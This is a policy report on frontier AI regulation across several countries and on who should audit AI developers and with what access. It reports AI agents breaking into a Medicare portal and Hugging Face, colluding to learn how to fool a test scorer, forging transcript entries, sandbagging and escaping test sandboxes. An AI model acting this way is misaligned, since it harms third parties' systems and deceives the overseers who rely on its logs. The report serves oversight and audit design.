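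They write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. That is a generous description of SB 53 itself, which lets the Office of Emergency Services review the reports it receives but gives it no right to test a model or read a developer's unredacted results. So far, California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Some of the report's contributors have since gone to work for the state or for developers, including one each at the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

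*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", pointing to developers' own warnings about biological threats and to the use of their models in cyberattacks. The July breach supports this criticism, since it didn't trigger even the disclosure the act was designed to secure.

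### Can Washington displace the state laws?

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law (preemption). Attempts to do this for AI failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December that year, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House needs Congress or the courts to override one. The White House published recommendations for a national law in March 2026 (cited in Institute for Family Studies, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026).

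The administration argues that 50 sets of rules would make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The volume of legislation gives this argument some support, as state legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* objects in particular to the spread of frontier rules, and says some states are combining them with child safety measures to get around Trump's order.

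That argument is weak against these three laws, though, because they share most of their text and their main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which few start-ups have. All three also let a developer report incidents under any equivalent federal rule that state officials recognise.

The order did not stop Illinois. Its bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican support, and the sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, answered Trump's threat by saying "we're pretty independent" (Fortune, 2026). Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to block state laws while passing none of its own, according to Broadband Breakfast. Congress had begun debating a bipartisan frontier bill by June, but as of November 2026 the bill appears not to have displaced any of the three state laws.

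Wiener thinks California's SB 53 would make a good national standard, while Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks it would be too weak. If Congress adopted California's rules as a minimum, states could still add to them. But if Congress barred states from adding their own rules, Illinois would lose its audit requirement, perhaps before the first auditor started work in 2028.

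## How do China, South Korea and Australia handle the same decisions?

China requires developers to pass a test before releasing a model, which none of the three American states does. The test mostly covers the content of a model's answers, not dangers such as cyberattacks. South Korea has a safety law for the largest models but is putting off most enforcement. Australia has no frontier developer, and its government plans to impose duties on foreign ones after an OpenAI agent broke into a public health website.

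### China's test before launch

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. Before offering such a service to the public, a company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public doesn't have to file.

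The company tests the service itself or hires an outside firm to do so, then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials can put their own questions to the model before they approve the filing.

The current national standard for these tests, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive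 services, such as medical information.

The standard's reference methods give these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
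| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |

The company draws the test questions from banks it builds itself. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others, and the company has to update it monthly. Another bank contains questions that the model should answer, and it has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss anything sensitive.

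These are much more definite than the American and European rules, which let developers choose their own pass marks. But a company that writes its own questions could write easy ones. Developers including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek also helped to draft the standard, alongside state bodies.

The 90% mark allows a model to produce 100 bad answers in 1,000, and an insult to someone's reputation counts the same as the promotion of terrorism. That may be tolerable for ordinary chatbot content, but it would be far too lenient for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because one useful answer could be enough.

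### What happens to a service that fails?

A service that misses a pass mark is "non-compliant" on that part of the assessment. The standard sets no penalty, but a company can't lawfully launch the service until it completes the filing. It can retrain the model and try again. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the filing but not of those that failed, so outsiders can't tell how often the test keeps a service off the market.

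After launch, officials can also inspect a service under the Interim Measures and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They can order the company to fix a violation, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. However, many Chinese developers let people download their models, and suspending a service wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

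The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after each important update. CSET doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### China's approach to frontier risks

The 31 risks don't include a model's ability to hack computers or escape human control. Instructions for making a weapon might count as content prohibited by law, but the standard doesn't measure how much a model could help someone build one.

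China has dealt with these dangers mainly through voluntary documents. In September 2025, a national standards committee published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The framework warns about loss of control over AI and about AI helping people with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test that companies have to pass.

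The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, is closer to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The framework is voluntary and sets "yellow lines", early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend development or release. The laboratory tested leading models that year and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line.

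Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, and Zhipu had already signed the Seoul commitments. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening its monitoring of AI risks and supervision of AI safety, but it doesn't set a threshold at which a developer has to stop.

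China's government could probably add tests for hacking or weapons to the filing process without creating a new regulator. But the process would still not cover models that a company used only internally.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the act's three main parts cover generative AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, and safety requirements for frontier models. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a powerful model used in a sensitive field could fall under two sets of rules.

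The safety requirements apply to "high-performance" AI, which the science ministry defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). That is practically the same threshold as California's. The companies responsible assess the risk themselves, and may have to put in place a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life, and report on what they have done.

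The minister can order a company to correct a violation or stop the activity. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000. An earlier IAPP analysis lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users that a product runs on AI, failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea, and disobeying the minister's orders. Poor risk management is not on that list, so the ministry could fine a developer for it only after the developer refused an order to improve. This fits the report in Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* that officials prefer corrective orders to penalties.

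An order to suspend a popular service could cost a developer far more than the fine. But the fine is 2% of California's maximum fine for a single violation, so it gives a large company little reason to obey.

The ministry is also allowing a grace period of at least one year. According to the US International Trade Administration, it is generally deferring investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the ministry has deferred only the fines, until 22 January 2027, and can still inspect companies, demand data and suspend services. Both accounts could be right if the ministry has kept its legal powers but chosen not to use them. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* notes that the government may extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market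 conditions.

### The Medicare breach

In Australia, a breach tested the government's ability to respond. On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models normally have. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament.

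The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old training and testing runs after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after discovering it. It emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister without mentioning the breach. An OpenAI executive later said that Altman hadn't known about it, although others in the company had.

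The government was slow too. Services Australia didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours and didn't confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A reporting law would have helped with OpenAI's month of silence, but it would also need to name an office to read reports promptly and pass them on.

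### The hearing of 6 October

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, but had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

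OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had found no breaches of Australian government systems by its agents.

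OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities, and said they would welcome a law on reporting, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Kwon said OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply" and that society's representatives should make more of these decisions.

A deadline alone wouldn't have revealed the breach in June, because OpenAI didn't know about it. Kwon said the company had since added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to.

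### What Australia plans to do

Australia's government had been moving away from binding rules. In December 2025 it put ten planned "mandatory guardrails" for AI on hold (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). It changed course in July 2026, before it knew about the breach, by announcing national standards for AI (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*). The breach therefore didn't start the push for legislation, but it appears to have strongly influenced the safety proposals.

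On 12 October, the parliamentary committee gave the prime minister its early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

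The Australian government announced its plan on 10 November. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, and follow updated standards. They would also have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents "rapidly". The AI Safety Institute would evaluate models and a new regulator would enforce the rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This would give Australia's institute the legal backing that Britain's lacks.

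Much of Australia's plan is still undecided. The government hasn't defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. It also hasn't set a reporting deadline or the size of the penalties. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

A separate government review of the breach made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One was to consider criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the rules. Another was a possible "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that it didn't take reasonable steps to stop (Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, so a company could argue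 that nobody had told the agent to break in. The new offence would depend on what precautions the company had taken. OpenAI has not been prosecuted over the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations. It proposes giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It also recommends barring regulators from penalising a company on the basis of certain incident information it must report by law, though they could still investigate independently. This might encourage companies to report fully. But if an agency would not have noticed a breach without the company's report, as may have been true of the Medicare portal, regulators could struggle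 to build a case from other evidence.

Developers that train models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. But those institutes can lose their access, as Britain's did in September.

Australia has some bargaining power despite its small market. OpenAI and Anthropic are waiting for approval of large Australian data centres where they plan to be the main customers. The government wants developers to train models in Australia, partly because it thinks this would give officials more "access and influence". This goal could also make ministers reluctant to impose strict conditions, since a developer could train its models elsewhere.

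### How the three compare

| | China | South Korea | Australia (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures the risk? | The company, against a national standard for content | The developer, if its model passes a computing threshold | The developer and the AI Safety Institute |
| Who can inspect? | The CAC | The science ministry, which is deferring most investigations | The AI Safety Institute and possibly embedded evaluators |
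| What follows a bad result? | No launch until the service passes; later, correction or suspension | An order to correct or stop, then a small fine for disobeying | Undecided, but with "significant penalties" for breaking the rules |

The Medicare agent shows why it matters when the duties begin. A Chinese company wouldn't have had to file a similar agent if it used the agent only for internal research. In South Korea, the safety duties would depend partly on how much computing went into the model, and a breach that injured nobody would probably not have been serious enough to investigate during the grace period. Australia's plan fits this case better because it covers development as well as release, and it would apply to any frontier company operating in the country. It would not apply to a foreign developer that did no business there, even if one of its agents broke into an Australian website.

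## Who should inspect, and what must they be able to see?

A government that requires inspections has to decide who does them and how much access they get. Even a skilled inspector with too little access can miss a serious problem, and one who depends on the company may hesitate to report it. Australia's parliamentary committee wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Sam Altman promised the same in September 2026, but the assessors OpenAI announced in November got much less, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

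### The candidates

A government could use its own staff, license private auditors, or rely on non-profit research groups. People from any of these could also work inside a company for months as embedded evaluators, instead of testing a model from outside.

| | Expertise | Independence | Legal power | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Strong in a few institutes, but scarce | No payment from developers, but exposed to politics | Yes, if a law grants it | Available |
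| Licensed private auditors | Good at checking records and controls; fewer can test models | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Only what a law gives them | Possible for some staff |
| Non-profit evaluators | Strong, but the groups are small | Better if they refuse developers' money, but they need developers' goodwill | None of their own | Not routine |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on who employs them; grows as they learn how the company works | At risk from close daily contact | Usually only a contract | Depends on who employs them |

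Security clearance matters in the United States because the National Security Agency's cyber tests and thresholds are classified. A non-profit without cleared staff couldn't tell whether a model had crossed those thresholds. Government staff are therefore the obvious choice for the most sensitive tests, but there are too few of them to do everything, as the EU's staffing problems show.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that enough talent exists outside government, naming METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms, but that no system requires and rewards their work. It may overestimate how many people are available, since CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the non-profits as a handful of small groups. Commercial testers such as Irregular, the security company that examined GPT-6 Astra, add some capacity,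 but a cybersecurity specialist can't necessarily judge biological risks or a company's decision-making.

Rival developers have the expertise too. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, with some outside safeguards relaxed so they wouldn't interfere with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. But few developers would open their unreleased models and training methods to a competitor, and two companies that inspect each other have a reason to be lenient.

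### What each level of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send the model questions and read its answers. Most audits at the time gave auditors only this access. The paper argues that they also need "white-box" access to the model's weights and inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. Many later proposals build on this argument.

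An auditor who can only query a model can still discover that it gives dangerous advice or that a known trick works on it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces direct evidence of the system's behavior and the queries are easy to repeat. But the answers reflect the model and its safeguards together. An auditor who saw only the ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra, which rarely wrote a demonstration exploit when asked, could easily underestimate what the model can do.

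**Versions without safeguards.** Access to less restricted versions of a model shows what an attacker might get after defeating the safeguards, and AISI negotiates for this access. The less restricted version of Astra usually wrote the exploit. Tests of such versions can still miss an ability that the model hides, and OpenAI's monitoring rarely caught Astra doing badly on purpose.

An auditor with access to a model's weights and internals can retrain a copy to see whether a hidden ability appears, or look at its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. These methods are far from perfect, and even if they worked perfectly, the auditor would learn only about that model, not about what else the company was running.

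Inspectors must be able to see training records and internal deployments, and to interview staff. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. An auditor could have examined every model on sale without learning that the research model existed. Training records and interviews can show that a company accidentally rewarded bad behaviour or that managers ignored a warning, but they can't rule out that the company withheld information.

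### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, turned these differences into a scale. They argue that an audit can describe a model accurately and still mislead people about the company. For example, the auditor may examine the best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal model, or the company may change a filter the day after the test. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and to state how much confidence each audit deserves.

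| AI Assurance Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Months; some access to internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
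| 3: High | Years; full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several audit teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Very little, in theory |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 need technology that doesn't exist yet, such as reliable ways to prove what a company's chips have been computing. They guess that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment begins soon. Level 4 is meant for situations such as checking an agreement between the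 US and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

Some of the contributors have a stake in more auditing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier audits. Other contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably do some of the auditing. But the scale is useful whoever does the audits. The White House Accord and Illinois's law both call for outside checks without specifying how much confidence the results should give, and a reader could easily mistake three weeks of queries for a thorough inspection.

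### What METR could and couldn't check

After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how its agents had behaved. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

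The agents were taking a hacking test whose creators estimated that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Many agents responded by looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, which nobody could have discovered by questioning a finished model.

OpenAI first gave the outside researchers two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it gave them a fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI was generous by industry standards, but an inspector with a legal right to the data wouldn't have had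 to depend on being invited back.

OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers didn't test OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its commercial products would have stopped the breach, although they thought the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

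The researchers couldn't fully trust the records. Some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes the researchers found were small experiments. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board's contents, agents had also gained administrator rights on a system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but couldn't rule it out. Future inspectors will need logs that the models under investigation can't alter.

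Three researchers had six days to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They couldn't read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes described malicious behaviour too favourably. The researchers didn't catch the model lying but weren't confident they would have noticed. Using another developer's model for part of the work might have reduced this risk.

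An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still feel pressure to keep its access. METR took no payment, though the researchers used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. The report says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. More worryingly, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, though they stand by their conclusions.

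METR has since proposed fuller investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. There may be many incidents to investigate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

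### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman soon matched the promise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, named the company's first evaluator as Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's" and could observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, but many details were still unsettled, including what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

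OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed public terms. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether monitoring would catch it. METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

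In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Apollo's terms on publication. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

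Apollo's staff have less access than an OpenAI employee would. They can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and if anybody else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would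 have.

How much these limits matter depends on what Apollo is investigating. Apollo mainly needs training data and saved versions of the model to learn whether training rewarded it for deceiving people, and OpenAI has agreed to provide a selection of both. But Apollo would need to hear from employees OpenAI hadn't chosen to learn whether a manager dismissed a warning.

Those employees may be wary of talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but an evaluator's right to interview staff is of little use if staff think they could be fired for an honest answer. A law could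 protect employees who give evidence to an approved evaluator, even when they aren't reporting a catastrophe or a crime.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Accenture is both Anthropic's evaluator and its business partner. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude, Anthropic's model. A damaging report from Faculty could hurt a product that its parent company, Accenture, helps to sell.

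More than 100 researchers signed a letter on evaluator independence the day Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The letter said an evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears not to meet the condition about other business. The letter also called for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

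Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, citing two cases from financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the American energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, after its auditor had for years approved accounts that included money that probably never existed. Dependence on a few clients is hard to avoid in AI, where only a few companies train frontier models.

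Aviation shows the risk of relying on inspectors who work inside the company. The US regulator let Boeing employees do some of its certification work on the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. A congressional committee later found that some of those employees hadn't passed important safety information to the regulator. Embedded evaluators don't work for the company they examine, which helps, but they will see its staff every day and may hope to be invited back.

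Refusing developers' money doesn't remove every doubt about an inspector. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks and other critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reported. The field is so small that most experts have worked with or for the companies they would inspect.

Several remedies would help:

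- **Let a regulator assign the auditor.** A developer then couldn't shop around for a lenient one. The European Commission can already appoint outside experts when it tests a model.
- **Pool the fees.** Developers would pay into a fund, and somebody else would pay the auditors from it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".
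- **Report to the state.** A regulator that received the full report could act on findings that the public version left out. Illinois's law falls short of this because it lets the developer redact the report first.
- **Inspect the auditors.** After Enron, the US created a board that inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.
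- **Protect evaluators from lawsuits.** Speakers at a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) called for "safe harbors", which would shield evaluators who test a system in good faith. Software security researchers already have some protection of this kind. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to auditors who follow good practice, so that careless ones remain liable.

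Assigning auditors and pooling their fees would address the conflict of interest most directly. Neither practice exists yet for American frontier audits, and Illinois's law doesn't provide for them. Insurers could also push for honest audits, because they would lose money if an auditor missed a serious problem. But the Fortune commentary points out that insurers currently struggle to cover frontier risks because they have no trusted outside assessment.

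### Secrecy, security and delay

Developers worry that an evaluator who has seen their training methods could share those methods with a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion included having company staff watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Having company staff present could discourage employees from speaking openly, and barring evaluators from working at two developers would seriously constrain evaluations because so few people can do them.

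The harder dispute is over publication, because information that is valuable to a competitor can also be evidence that a model is dangerous. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

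A reasonable compromise is to give the regulator and the company's board the full report, and the public a shorter version in which the auditor explains how any redactions affect the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Evaluators need secrecy too, so that developers can't train models on their tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation when the evaluator lacks this protection. The European Commission's ban on logging meets part of this need.

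Security is a stronger reason for caution. Each person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them, and a dangerous test can itself cause harm. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models escaped from supposedly sealed cybersecurity test environments into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is investigating. AISI had a similar accident in July. An outside evaluator that turns off a model's safeguards therefore needs at least the containment and live monitoring that a developer should have, and the contract or law should specify who must stop the test and warn the victims.

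A level 2 audit takes months, and a developer may release several models in that time. Requiring a full audit before each release would slow developers considerably, and some of the results would be out of date by the time the auditor finished. Brundage and colleagues propose regular reviews of what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. Major releases and serious incidents would lead to extra reviews, and software would monitor everyday changes to the models and their safeguards. An auditor who already knew the company could then concentrate on what was new in a model, which would take less time than starting again.

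## Can a test result carry a legal consequence?

If a regulator blocks a model or fines its developer because of a test, the developer can dispute in court what the test proved. Today's tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it doesn't.

### Finding an ability and failing to find one

One success is enough to prove that a model can do something. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, and it succeeded in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

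The proof covers only the conditions AISI tested. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. Applying a rule about well-defended systems, such as OpenAI's definition of Critical, would require other evidence.

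A failure is weaker evidence because it can have many causes. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, another AISI simulation, which includes the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI warned that the result didn't show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Each attempt was also limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and the model's performance was still improving as it approached that limit.

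AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A certificate that Mythos Preview couldn't do this would have been out of date within weeks. Some people also thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from the earlier, weaker version, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. A legal finding would need to specify the version, the tools it had and how much computing the testers allowed.

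Testers can also miss a problem because they didn't think to look for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### What ten runs can establish

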